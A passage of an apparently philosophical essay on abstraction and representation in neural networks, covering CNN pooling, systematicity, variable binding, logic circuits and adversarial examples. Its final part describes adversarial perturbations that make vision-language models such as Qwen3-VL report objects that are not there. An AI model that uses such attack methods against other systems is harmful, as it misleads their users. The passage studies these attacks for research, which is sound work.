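The filter gives 1 where the row turns from dark to light and −1 where it turns back, and rectification removes the −1. In the second row, the dark-to-light edge has moved one pixel to the right, but the pooled output is the same, so it shows that there is an edge on the left but not exactly where. In the third row, the edge has moved one pixel further, into the other neighbourhood, and the output changes. A single round of pooling therefore tolerates only some small shifts. Tolerance grows with depth because later layers pool over values that already summarise larger areas. Pooling over filters for different orientations can similarly make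 a network tolerant of rotation.

Buckner uses chairs as his test case because the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 1991 that no program could find arbitrary chairs in arbitrary images. By 2018, convolutional networks could find chairs in a collection of cluttered photographs with 50% to 70% accuracy, although chairs were the hardest of its 20 categories. Convolutional networks are also used outside vision. AlphaGo, which beat one of the best human Go players in 2016, used them to recognise board patterns that stay much the same when rotated or shifted.

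A network that tolerates changes in properties such as an object's position and size can still represent them. Buckner cites a 2016 finding that such properties were easiest to read from the deepest layers of a network trained to name objects. Other networks can run the transformations roughly in reverse and draw new chairs from chosen angles, and Buckner uses this to explain where Hume's examples come from. But Buckner doubts that convolution and pooling alone could detect the most abstract properties, such as the number of things in a set or the validity of an argument. An argument form stays valid whatever its terms refer to, and it is unclear how pooling over neighbouring values could ignore such large differences.

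### Whether similarity can add up to a concept

Lopes (2023), in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, accepts Buckner's description of the networks and argues that it means they cannot have concepts. The argument comes from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. A red triangle resembles a red square in one respect and a green triangle in another. For a network to have the concept of red, something must determine which respect is relevant. If the network can rely only on similarities to earlier pictures, we can ask in which respect those pictures were similar, and the answer will mention further similarities, without end. Naming the respect does not end the regress, because grasping the respect in which red things are alike already requires the concept of red, which makes the explanation circular.

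Lopes concludes that classifiers represent only what W. V. Quine called "half-entities", blends of similar appearances that are, for example, cat-like without being cats. To represent objects, a system must be able to express identity and quantity, for instance that this cat is the one from yesterday, or that there are two cats. Lopes proposes that a separate system of symbols, a language of thought, provides this ability, and that statistical learning only triggers the right symbol.

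The regress would be a problem for a theory in which a thinker has to notice each similarity before forming the concept, but a network doesn't have to notice similarities. The first two rows of pixels in the table give the same output because the filter and the pooling treat them alike, not because the network compares them with earlier rows. In a trained network, the weights determine which similarities count. Training set them that way because it improved the answers, and the explanation needs no further step. Lopes could reply that the people who labelled the photographs already had the concepts, but so do parents who correct a child's use of "cat", and it isn't circular to say that the child learned the concept from them.

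Lopes's point about objects is better supported. GoogLeNet has one output per category, so it cannot register that a photograph shows two pandas, or the same panda as the last photograph. Tests of CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, found a related weakness. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, a critique of Buckner's later work, reports that CLIP was over 92% accurate on single objects, such as a red cube. Its accuracy fell to 31.4% on new combinations of two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere, and it was never right on new spatial relations, such as a cube behind a cylinder. A model that registers red, blue, cube and sphere, but not which colour belongs to which shape, has something close to half-entities. These results cover only what CLIP had learned, so they leave open what a network could learn without a separate system of symbols.

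### Rules that ignore what their inputs are about

*Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (Shea, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of computational step. A content-specific step is reliable only because of what its particular input and output represent. Moving from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" is reasonable because dogs bark, but the same step can't be used to draw conclusions about parrots. A non-content-specific step is reliable whatever the representations are about. The inference about Abe the sparrow is an example, because it works equally well for "All meerkats are skittish" and a meerkat called Oleg. Such a step needs only a procedure that treats sparrows and meerkats the same way, not variables like the *x* in algebra.

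Shea thinks that most steps between the layers of an image classifier are content-specific. Different arrangements of edges lead to different shapes, and what the network does with pictures of trains is no guide to what it should do with pictures of cherries. This is true even when the network uses the same filter at every position, because the filter still responds differently to different patterns of edges. Content-specific steps are quick but need a lot of training. Some later networks also stored past situations and compared each one with the present by the same procedure, regardless of what it contained. According to Shea, human concepts are so useful because they are used in both kinds of step. We recognise a cat at a glance, by a content-specific step, and can then use the concept in any argument about cats.

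Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had raised a related problem in 1988 about systematicity, their name for the regular link between understanding "Jerry loves Paul" and understanding "Paul loves Jerry". A classical symbolic system is systematic by design, because it builds both sentences from the same three symbols and its procedures respond to how the symbols are arranged. A network might instead have a separate pattern of activations for each whole sentence, and could learn one sentence without the other. Millière and Buckner explain that this creates a dilemma for anyone who models the mind with networks. Either the networks fail to be systematic, or they succeed only by implementing a classical symbolic system.

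In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) challenged the claim that networks are not systematic. In their task, as *Compositional-ARC* (2025) describes it, a transformer sees a few instructions in made-up words, with the symbol sequences they stand for, and must work out what a new instruction means. For example, if "dax" stands for a red dot, "lug" for a blue dot and "dax fep" for three red dots, then "lug fep" should mean three blue dots. Lake and Baroni trained the network on many such miniature languages, each with different rules, so memorising any one of them did not help. On new languages, the network was as accurate as people and made similar mistakes. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a comparable success with combinations of colours and animals. Like people, that network learned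 better when similar examples came in blocks.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) found several examples that Lake and Baroni's network could not handle reliably. According to Millière and Buckner's summary of the criticism, the network failed when an instruction called for more repetitions than any in training, and its performance depended on which word went with which meaning. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) adds that the training method neither guarantees systematic behaviour nor explains it where it occurs.

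Requiring a guarantee of systematicity is stricter than requiring a network to do as well as people, who are not perfectly systematic in these experiments either. The failures with extra repetitions are stronger evidence against abstract representations, because a network that can repeat a dot three times but no more has learned something narrower than repetition.

### A network that learned to track variables

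Behaviour alone cannot show what such a network has learned, so Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) examined the internal workings of one in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* Variable binding means linking a name to a value so that a system can look the value up later. The researchers trained a small transformer on 450,000 short programs. A simplified program might contain the lines *k* = 2, *j* = *k*, *b* = *j* and *w* = *j*, and then ask for *w*. The network has to trace *w* to *j* to *k*, ignore *b*, and answer 2. The real programs had 17 lines and required up to four steps to reach the number.

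For the first 800 rounds of training, the network was right about 12% of the time and had learned only that the answer is a digit. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the network had learned a shortcut, giving the number on the first or second line, where long chains often start. Much later, accuracy rose above 99.9% on programs outside the training set.

To see how the trained network did this, Wu and colleagues copied each program with a different starting number, then moved the network's activations on the copy into its run on the original. If the moved activations carried the value, the answer should change to the new number. This let them follow the number from line to line through successive layers. Digits and variable names occupied separate sets of directions in the activations. Swapping activations along only the digit directions had the predicted effect 92% of the time, compared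 with 87% for only the name directions. The network also reused one attention component in two steps of the chain instead of learning each step separately.

The network learned this procedure from examples, and the procedure is non-content-specific, at least for any letter and any digit. This counts against the idea that a network needs a ready-made system of symbols to keep track of which items belong together. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that the network merely implements such a system, but that would be a reason to say that the network represents, since they took symbolic systems to contain representations.

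However, the trained network still mostly used the shortcut when the answer was on the first line, and used the general method only where the shortcut would fail. Wu and colleagues also tested no chains longer than those in training, so the network may have learned to take up to four steps rather than to follow a chain to its end.

Language models trained on ordinary text have a comparable mechanism. According to Wu and colleagues, a 2024 study by Feng and Steinhardt found that all sufficiently large models in the Pythia and LLaMA families mark a thing and its attribute as belonging together by adding a kind of tag to the activations for each. Tags from one task still worked when moved to another. This transfer is evidence of abstraction across domains, as is Claude 3.5 Haiku's use of the same features for "opposite" in three languages.

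### When knowledge interferes with logic

Whether an argument is valid doesn't depend on its subject, so logic is a demanding test of general rules. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 Medium, a language model from 2019, completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The right answer is C. Early layers favour B, because "All A are" was followed by B earlier in the text. Later, a group of attention components, called a circuit, detects that B has occurred twice, and one of them lowers B's score, which leaves C as the best answer. When Kim and colleagues disabled all the other attention components, the circuit alone fully restored the model's performance on arguments with letters. It also worked with numbers, and with "each" in place of "all".

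With real words, the circuit was still necessary in every case, but how well it worked by itself depended on whether the premises were true. It recovered much of the model's performance on arguments like "All men are humans. All humans are mortal", but not on ones like "All pilots are people. All people are blond". Kim and colleagues infer that other components, which carry knowledge about the world, interfere with the circuit. The result would also fit a model that needs extra components for odd premises, but another experiment supports their reading. Replacing the subject of the argument, which should make no difference, hardly affected the model's preference for the right answer when the terms were letters, but weakened it considerably when they were words.

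The circuit is also less general than a rule of logic. Of the 15 forms of syllogism that are valid without further assumptions, GPT-2 Medium completed only four correctly at least 60% of the time. On the worst form, it was right 4% of the time. The circuit suppresses a term that occurs twice, which helps with some arguments but is different from deriving the conclusion from the premises.

More recent models have a similar weakness. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-32B on judging whether syllogisms were valid, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning.

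| Argument | Correct when answering at once | Correct after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, with a true conclusion | 100% | 98.7% |
| Valid, with a false conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid, with a true conclusion | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid, with a false conclusion | 98.0% | 100% |

To find the source of the bias, they averaged the activations for arguments that the model called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid:

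$$v_{\text{validity}} = \mu_{\text{valid}} - \mu_{\text{invalid}}$$

They computed a direction for plausibility in the same way, from statements the model labeled true or false. It was similar to the validity direction, with a cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Directions for two other concepts, harmlessness and belonging to a broader category, had little similarity to the validity direction. Adding the plausibility direction to the activations could change the model's answer about validity. Across ten models, the more similar the validity and plausibility directions were, the stronger the bias.

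People also fail in this way. In experiments going back to the 1980s, they often accepted bad arguments for conclusions they believed. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found similar patterns in people and language models on three kinds of reasoning problem, including syllogisms. If interference from world knowledge showed that a system has no abstract representations, then people would have none either.

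### The charge of limited abstraction in late 2026

For years the best evidence of limited abstraction was that networks failed at puzzles most people could solve, notably those in the ARC-AGI tests. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule and must apply that rule to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues report in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

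ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with interactive environments whose rules and goals the system has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored below 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

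AI has also produced new results in mathematics, a highly abstract subject. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (July 2026) wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. GeekRadar (December 2026) reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, in December, and that the proof-checking language Lean confirmed the main result.

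These results show that systems built on neural networks can do work that requires abstraction, since they could not have retrieved a stored answer to a problem that nobody had solved. The results are also hard to reconcile with the view that networks succeed only on cases similar to those in training, unless "similar" is defined broadly enough to include new mathematics.

Performance is a poor guide to internal format, though. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that written reasoning removed most of Qwen2.5-32B's bias towards plausible conclusions, but the model's directions for validity and plausibility remained about as similar as before. Its answers had become much more abstract than the measured states. Perhaps writing out the steps lets a model apply a simple procedure to one line at a time, much as Shea's networks with a memory could. The general rule would then be partly in the text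 and not in any single pattern of activations. Scores can also depend on what surrounds the model, as the gap between 70.3% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3 shows. Many local rules can together produce nearly perfect answers, as they do in Othello-GPT.

The remaining criticism is that, internally, networks often combine a general method with shortcuts and mix content into representations that should be independent of it. The evidence comes from models far weaker than those of late 2026, so the criticism may not apply to the strongest models, and we can't tell from their scores whether it does.

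### Whether representation requires abstraction

Some critics go further and infer from limited abstraction that networks do not represent the world at all. Their argument needs a premise about representation:

1. A state represents something in the world only if it abstracts from the particular inputs through which the system encounters that thing.
2. The states of networks abstract only to a limited degree.
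3. So the states of networks do not represent things in the world.

The first premise is partly true, because tolerance helps settle whether a state is about a thing or about the light it reflects. If a state occurs whenever there is a panda, across many positions, sizes and kinds of light, then it goes with the panda more reliably than with any single pattern of pixels. A state that occurred for only one exact arrangement of pixels would represent at most that arrangement.

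But this requires only modest abstraction. A toad's visual states respond to small, dark, moving things in different places, which on Neander's view is enough for them to represent such things. A structural standard requires somewhat more, but the random-game version of Othello-GPT largely meets it. The argument therefore works only if its first premise requires much more abstraction than these standards do.

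None of the main standards requires general rules either. Shea, who thinks that most steps in an image classifier are content-specific, still counts the patterns of activation in its hidden layers as representations. These views are consistent because a content-specific step is, by definition, reliable because of what its input and output represent. A critic who says that networks take only such steps has therefore already accepted that they represent something.

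Limited abstraction is good evidence that a network lacks concepts, or has them only in part, if having a concept means being able to combine it freely with others and reason with it about any subject. Lopes would add that a system without concepts does not represent objects. But by that standard, toads and much of human vision do not represent objects either.

A more plausible consequence of limited abstraction is that a state represents something narrower than its label suggests. The circuit in GPT-2 Medium may represent that a term has occurred twice rather than that a conclusion follows. The shortcut in Wu and colleagues' network may represent the number on the first line rather than the value of *w*. Such states can still represent their narrower subjects correctly or incorrectly.

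If we explain away every mistake by narrowing the content of a representation, the disjunction problem returns. For example, when Qwen2.5-32B rejects a valid argument because the conclusion is false, it may have misrepresented the argument as invalid. Or its internal state may accurately represent a blend of validity and plausibility, in which case only the answer is wrong.

The evidence leans towards misrepresentation. Among arguments with false conclusions, the model labelled 61% of the valid ones as valid but only 2% of the invalid ones, so it was responding to validity and not just to plausibility. Bertolazzi and colleagues also found that separating the directions for validity and plausibility reduced the bias and made the model more accurate, as we would expect if plausibility was distorting the model's information about validity. To be more certain, we would need to know whether training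 ever rewarded the model for accepting valid arguments with false conclusions.

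## Finding which features of the input a network relies on

In ordinary text, valid arguments probably tend to have plausible conclusions, so a language model that confuses validity with plausibility will still be right much of the time. Similarly, an image classifier can recognize pandas by their black eye patches or by a fine pattern of pixels that accompanies the patches, and its accuracy on new photographs will not show which it uses. Adversarial examples help to determine this, because a tiny change to a picture can reverse the fine pattern while leaving the eye patches intact.

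### Robust and non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues define a feature of the input as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number. One function might measure how furry the picture looks, and another how strongly a faint grid of pixels is present. They define these features for two categories, such as dogs and cats, so the label *y* is either +1 or −1. They scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

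A feature is useful if it goes with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

𝔼 is the average over all pictures. If *f* tends to be positive for dogs (+1) and negative for cats (−1), the product of *f* and the label is positive on average, and ρ measures how closely they are linked.

A feature is robustly useful if it still goes with the label after the most damaging small change:

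$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} \, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

Here δ is a change to the picture, Δ is the set of changes that count as small, and inf gives the lowest value of the product over those changes. A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition, but its average in the second formula is below zero. It predicts the label in ordinary pictures, but a small chosen change can make it predict the wrong one.

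People decide which changes to an input count as small, but those changes may be large compared with the differences between categories. Suppose a faint pattern has an average strength of +0.01 in photographs of dogs and −0.01 in photographs of cats, with a standard deviation of 0.004 in each. Each average is 2.5 standard deviations from zero, so the pattern's sign alone separates the two categories about 99.4% of the time. Nothing in ordinary training favors ears or tails over such a pattern. But a change of 0.02, far too small for a person to notice, turns a typical dog value into a typical cat value. Ilyas and colleagues see adversarial examples as a "human phenomenon" because the differences that predict labels are not always the ones that look large to people.

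### Why the most accurate classifier can be the most fragile

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple model to show how relying on fragile features can improve accuracy. In a version with round numbers, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 90% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Another 100 weak features vary independently around 0.2 times the label, each with a standard deviation of 1.

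A single weak feature is almost worthless, since its sign matches the label only about 58% of the time. Averaging all 100 keeps the mean at 0.2 times the label but cuts the standard deviation to 1/√100, or 0.1. The mean is now two standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.2}{0.1}\right) = \Phi(2) \approx 97.7\%$$

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The weak features together beat the strong one.

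Now suppose that an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.4, less than half of a weak feature's ordinary variation. Shifting each weak feature against the label moves the mean of their average from 0.2 to −0.2 times the label, and accuracy falls to Φ(−2), about 2.3%. The strong feature's accuracy stays at 90%, because the same shift turns a 1 into 0.6, which is still positive. By the definitions, the strong feature is robust because its average link with the label stays positive, falling from 0.8 to 0.4. The weak features are not robust, because the link for each falls from 0.2 to −0.2.

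Using both kinds of feature does not solve the problem. The best possible combination is right about 98.8% of the time on ordinary data, but only about 6.7% of the time when the attacker shifts the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues proved a general limit for data of this kind. If the strong feature is right with probability *p*, a classifier with an error rate of *e* on ordinary data has an accuracy under attack of at most

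$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

With *p* = 0.9, this limit is nine times the error rate, so a classifier that is right 98% of the time can be right at most 18% of the time under attack. More training data would not help, because the weak features do predict the label.

### Filtering out the non-robust features

Whether real photographs contain such features is a separate question. Nobody can list all the features of a photograph and delete the non-robust ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used a classifier as a filter. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories such as dogs, frogs and ships, and with a common type of convolutional network called ResNet-50. The first experiment had four steps:

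1. They trained a classifier to withstand small changes.
2. For each training photograph, they drew a second photograph at random, whatever its category. They then adjusted the second one's pixels until the classifier's last-but-one layer had nearly the same activations for both.
3. They gave the adjusted picture the label of the first photograph.
4. They trained a new network on the adjusted pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on ordinary photographs.

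The adjusted picture has the features that the robust classifier uses to recognise the first photograph. Its other features come from the randomly drawn photograph, so they do not help predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues call the resulting training set "robustified". As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary classifier in step 1.

The table gives each network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 test photographs. The limits of 0.25 and 0.5 apply to the total change to a photograph, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its colour values, where each value runs from 0 to 1. A total change of 0.5 spread evenly over the picture would change each colour value by about 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 255.

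| Training pictures and method | Unaltered photographs | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original, trained to withstand changes | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robustified, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Control, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The same design and ordinary training thus produced a fairly robust network once the non-robust features stopped predicting the labels, so the fragility of ordinary classifiers is not simply a fault in how engineers design or train them. The control shows that the adjustment procedure does not create robustness by itself. The control pictures mostly look like the randomly drawn photographs, so their labels look wrong to a person. A network trained on them still classified 87.7% of ordinary photographs correctly.

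The robustness was only partial, and it looked weaker in later tests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with a more reliable suite of attacks. When each colour value could change by up to 4 steps in 255, one network trained on robustified pictures was right 12.4% of the time, compared with 14.4% under the older kind of test. They concluded that features of the data are not the only source of the problem, and that the training method has to change too.

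### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

In their second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify photographs. They chose a wrong category for each training photograph, altered the photograph slightly so that an ordinary classifier put it in that category, and changed its label to match. A person would see, for example, a normal photograph of a dog labeled "frog". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

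They assigned the wrong categories at random in one version of the experiment and, in another, by a fixed rule that moved every category to the next one on the list. They also ran the experiment on larger photographs from ImageNet, sorted into nine broad groups of animals. Guessing would give an accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on the animals.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine animal groups |
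|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, wrong category chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, wrong category chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The result for the fixed rule is more telling, although the accuracy is lower. Under this rule every dog in the training set has the label "frog", so a network that learned from the visible shapes would call real dogs frogs and get almost everything wrong. On CIFAR-10 the network made this kind of mistake for only 16.2% of test photographs and classified 43.7% correctly, so it had learned more from the tiny alterations than from what a person sees in the pictures.

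The random version is open to another explanation. An alteration that pushes a dog towards "frog" may also make the picture slightly greener or rounder, and a network could learn from these faint traces of visible features. Gabriel Goh showed that such leakage occurs. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agreed in their reply to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), but pointed out that leakage cannot explain the result for the fixed rule, where the visible features consistently favour the wrong answer. In a control experiment that supports their argument, a robust classifier guided the alterations, and the new network mostly learned the visible features. It gave the shifted label for 65.5% of test photographs and the true label for 5.8%.

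Another critic, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network had merely copied the old one by learning from its labels. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this is close to their own explanation. Copying passes on whatever features the first network used, and the second network can succeed on real photographs only if some of those features are useful for classifying them.

The experiment therefore shows that the alterations contain information about the wrong category. A network that learned "frog" from altered dogs could recognise real frogs, so some of the patterns added to the dogs must also occur in photographs of frogs. The alterations would not have taught another network anything about frogs if adversarial examples were merely odd behaviour on inputs unlike any in training, as many researchers had thought. The altered panda may likewise have contained a pattern found in real photographs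 of gibbons, which would matter for deciding what GoogLeNet's states represent.

### Why one alteration can fool many networks

Non-robust features also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, which Szegedy and colleagues had observed in 2013. In the example with 100 weak features, every accurate classifier has to rely heavily on them, so a shift that makes one classifier fail will make the others fail too. Networks trained on photographs of the same things may learn the same non-robust features, even if their designs and training pictures differ.

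Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five types of network on the pictures they had altered with a ResNet-50 under the fixed rule. Some types learned much more from these pictures than others, and those that learned most were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50. This correlation covers only five designs, but it is what we would expect if transfer depends on shared features.

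Adversarial examples still transfer between much larger systems. GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 all reported sheep in the altered photograph of a motorboat. Shared non-robust features are one possible reason, but showing this would require training experiments like those on CIFAR-10.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Other adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for alterations that would fool one classifier but not ten others trained on the same photographs. These alterations also failed to fool new classifiers not used in the search. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with the fixed rule, using both these alterations and standard ones.

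| | Standard alterations | Nakkiran's alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled the original classifier | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Fooled a new classifier in the same way | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| New network trained on them gave the true label | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| New network trained on them gave the shifted label | 27.3% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on Nakkiran's altered pictures learned to call dogs "frog", as a person would if taught from the same pictures. The alterations exploited quirks of one classifier and added nothing that predicts real categories. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots in one set of weights.

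Nakkiran's results also suggest that networks do not always rely more on the fragile patterns. When the limit applied to each colour value instead of to the total change, a network trained on standard alterations gave the true label for 23.7% of test photographs and the shifted one for 40.4%. It had learned from both kinds of feature, but more from the visible ones.

Nakkiran also built a task in which fragility cannot come from the data. The pictures are entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule based on brightness would withstand large changes to the pictures. But a network trained until it had memorised nearly all of the 10,000 examples, including the wrong labels, became so fragile that changing each pixel value by 0.01 could flip its answer for almost every test picture. A network stopped after one pass through the examples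 was robust. The fragility came from overfitting, which means learning accidental details of the training set.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted all of this. They had claimed only that many adversarial examples use useful features, not that all do, so correcting a network's quirks would not remove the problem. They added that Nakkiran's alterations did not transfer to other networks and that networks trained on them learned nothing useful, as their account of transfer predicts.

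Nakkiran's objection to the definition is harder to answer. Under Ilyas and colleagues' formula, every dataset has useful non-robust features, so finding that photographs have them reveals nothing particular to photographs. Such a feature can be made by adding to any robust feature a faint signal that is absent from ordinary pictures. The sum has the same values as the original feature on all ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse it by inserting the signal. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their framework allows these constructions, but argued that the experiments exclude them. If the alterations had changed only the useless signal, the network trained under the fixed rule would have learned the visible part with the wrong label and failed on real photographs. The evidence for useful non-robust features therefore comes more from the training experiments than from the definition.

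### How fragile patterns relate to visible ones

A fragile pattern could be an accident of the photographs, such as a trace left by a type of camera that people often use to photograph frogs, or a small part of something visible, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) proposed in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features are small parts of something visible, and so are entangled with robust features.

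To test this, they trained classifiers on pictures that look mislabelled, so that the classifiers would learn mainly non-robust features. They then tested the classifiers on robustified pictures, in which only robust features should predict the category. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the classifiers should have done no better than chance.

With randomly chosen wrong categories, they scored 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10 and 24% to 31% on the nine animal groups. The fixed rule, which guards against leakage, gave 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, barely above chance, and 22% to 24% on the animals. Some fragile patterns therefore seem to accompany visible ones, but the scores are low, and the evidence from CIFAR-10 is weak once leakage is ruled out.

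Springer and colleagues also found that networks share more of their robust features than their fragile ones. They filtered test pictures through a second classifier, as in the first experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 58.3% of the pictures filtered through an ordinary classifier and 79.9% of those filtered through one that could withstand very small changes. Part of the difference may arise simply because pictures filtered through an ordinary classifier still look much like the random photographs they started from. But adversarial examples made for slightly robust classifiers also transferred better, which supports the idea that networks share features of this kind.

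### Whether the features help with other kinds of learning

The networks described so far all learned from labels. Li and colleagues argued that a feature should count as useful only if it also helps networks that learn in other ways. They tested three types of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled pictures. In contrastive learning, the network learns to give similar activations to different versions of one picture. In masked modelling, it fills in hidden parts of a picture, and in diffusion, it removes added noise.

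They trained networks of each type on robustified pictures and on the non-robust ones from the control procedure. They then trained a linear probe on the activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy of the same method on normal photographs. A score of 1 would mean that the filtered pictures gave the same accuracy as normal ones.

On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, the non-robust pictures scored 0.645 with labels, 0.074 with contrastive learning and 0.141 with diffusion. The robustified pictures scored 0.880, 0.775 and 0.861 respectively. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four types of learning was 0.307 for the non-robust pictures and 0.791 for the robustified ones. Adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even those of the same design.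 Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of learning, like a secret mark added to every picture in a category.

This is good evidence that networks pick up different features when they learn in different ways, but weaker evidence that the features are not real. The non-robust pictures mostly look like randomly chosen photographs, and a network that learns without labels will tend to encode what is visible in them rather than a faint pattern that only matters for the label. It would therefore score badly even if the pattern reliably indicated the category in real photographs. The comparison with a secret mark is also imperfect, because someone has to add a mark, whereas the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found help to classify unaltered photographs.

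### What adversarial training changes and costs

Engineers can discourage a network from using fragile features by training it on altered pictures. Instead of minimising the loss *L* on the original pictures, adversarial training chooses weights θ that minimise the loss after the most damaging permitted change to each one:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\,\right]$$

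The program searches for a damaging change to each picture, adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting loss, and repeats. In the example with 100 weak features, this procedure produces a classifier that relies only on the strong feature. Its accuracy is 90% with or without an attack, whereas a classifier that averages the weak features gets 97.7% without an attack and 2.3% with one.

In real networks, adversarial training changes which parts of a picture the network relies on. Tsipras and colleagues mapped how strongly each pixel affected the loss, and the maps for robust networks matched what people see in the pictures much better than the maps for ordinary networks did. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes the same contrast for scans of organs, where the maps for a robust classifier made more anatomical sense. This means that the robust network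 has stopped depending on one class of patterns that people do not use, though it may still classify pictures differently from people.

Robust networks take more computing time to train, because the program has to search for new changes at every step. They may also need more training data, and they are usually less accurate on normal pictures. *Ignition Phase* (2025) still describes this drop in accuracy as common. In the networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 90.8%. In the smaller networks that Springer and colleagues trained on the nine animal groups, it fell from 94.8% to 82.9%.

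If fragile patterns really predict categories, a network that stops using them should lose some accuracy, so the drop is expected. But it does not prove that accuracy and robustness always conflict. Ilyas and colleagues describe data on which a classifier could be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, yet ordinary training would still produce a fragile one. People seem to be both accurate and robust, although Tsipras and colleagues note that networks have outscored people on some image tests, perhaps by using fragile patterns.

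Adversarial training can also improve accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that it helped when training examples were scarce, especially with handwritten digits. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of unaltered test pictures on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the standard networks on these pictures. Such a feature can predict the category on average and still be wrong about a particular picture.

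Training a network to withstand changes to its input protects it only against the kinds of changes used in training. Most researchers use small changes to pixel values because these are easy to define, but Engstrom and colleagues agree that they are a small part of what a network should withstand. A classifier trained to withstand them may still misclassify a rotated picture.

### Vision-language models in 2026

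Systems that answer questions about pictures are far more capable than the classifiers of 2019, but they remain sensitive to tiny changes. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, tested two open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, on 469 pairs of photographs. They altered the first photograph in each pair slightly, with the aim of making the model report the main object in the second. A replacement counted as complete only if the model named the wrong object, confirmed that it was there and denied that the real one was. The results for Qwen3-VL were:

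| Largest change to any colour value | Model confirmed the wrong object | Complete replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps in 255 | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| 4 steps in 255 | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8 steps in 255 | 98.3% | 64.4% |

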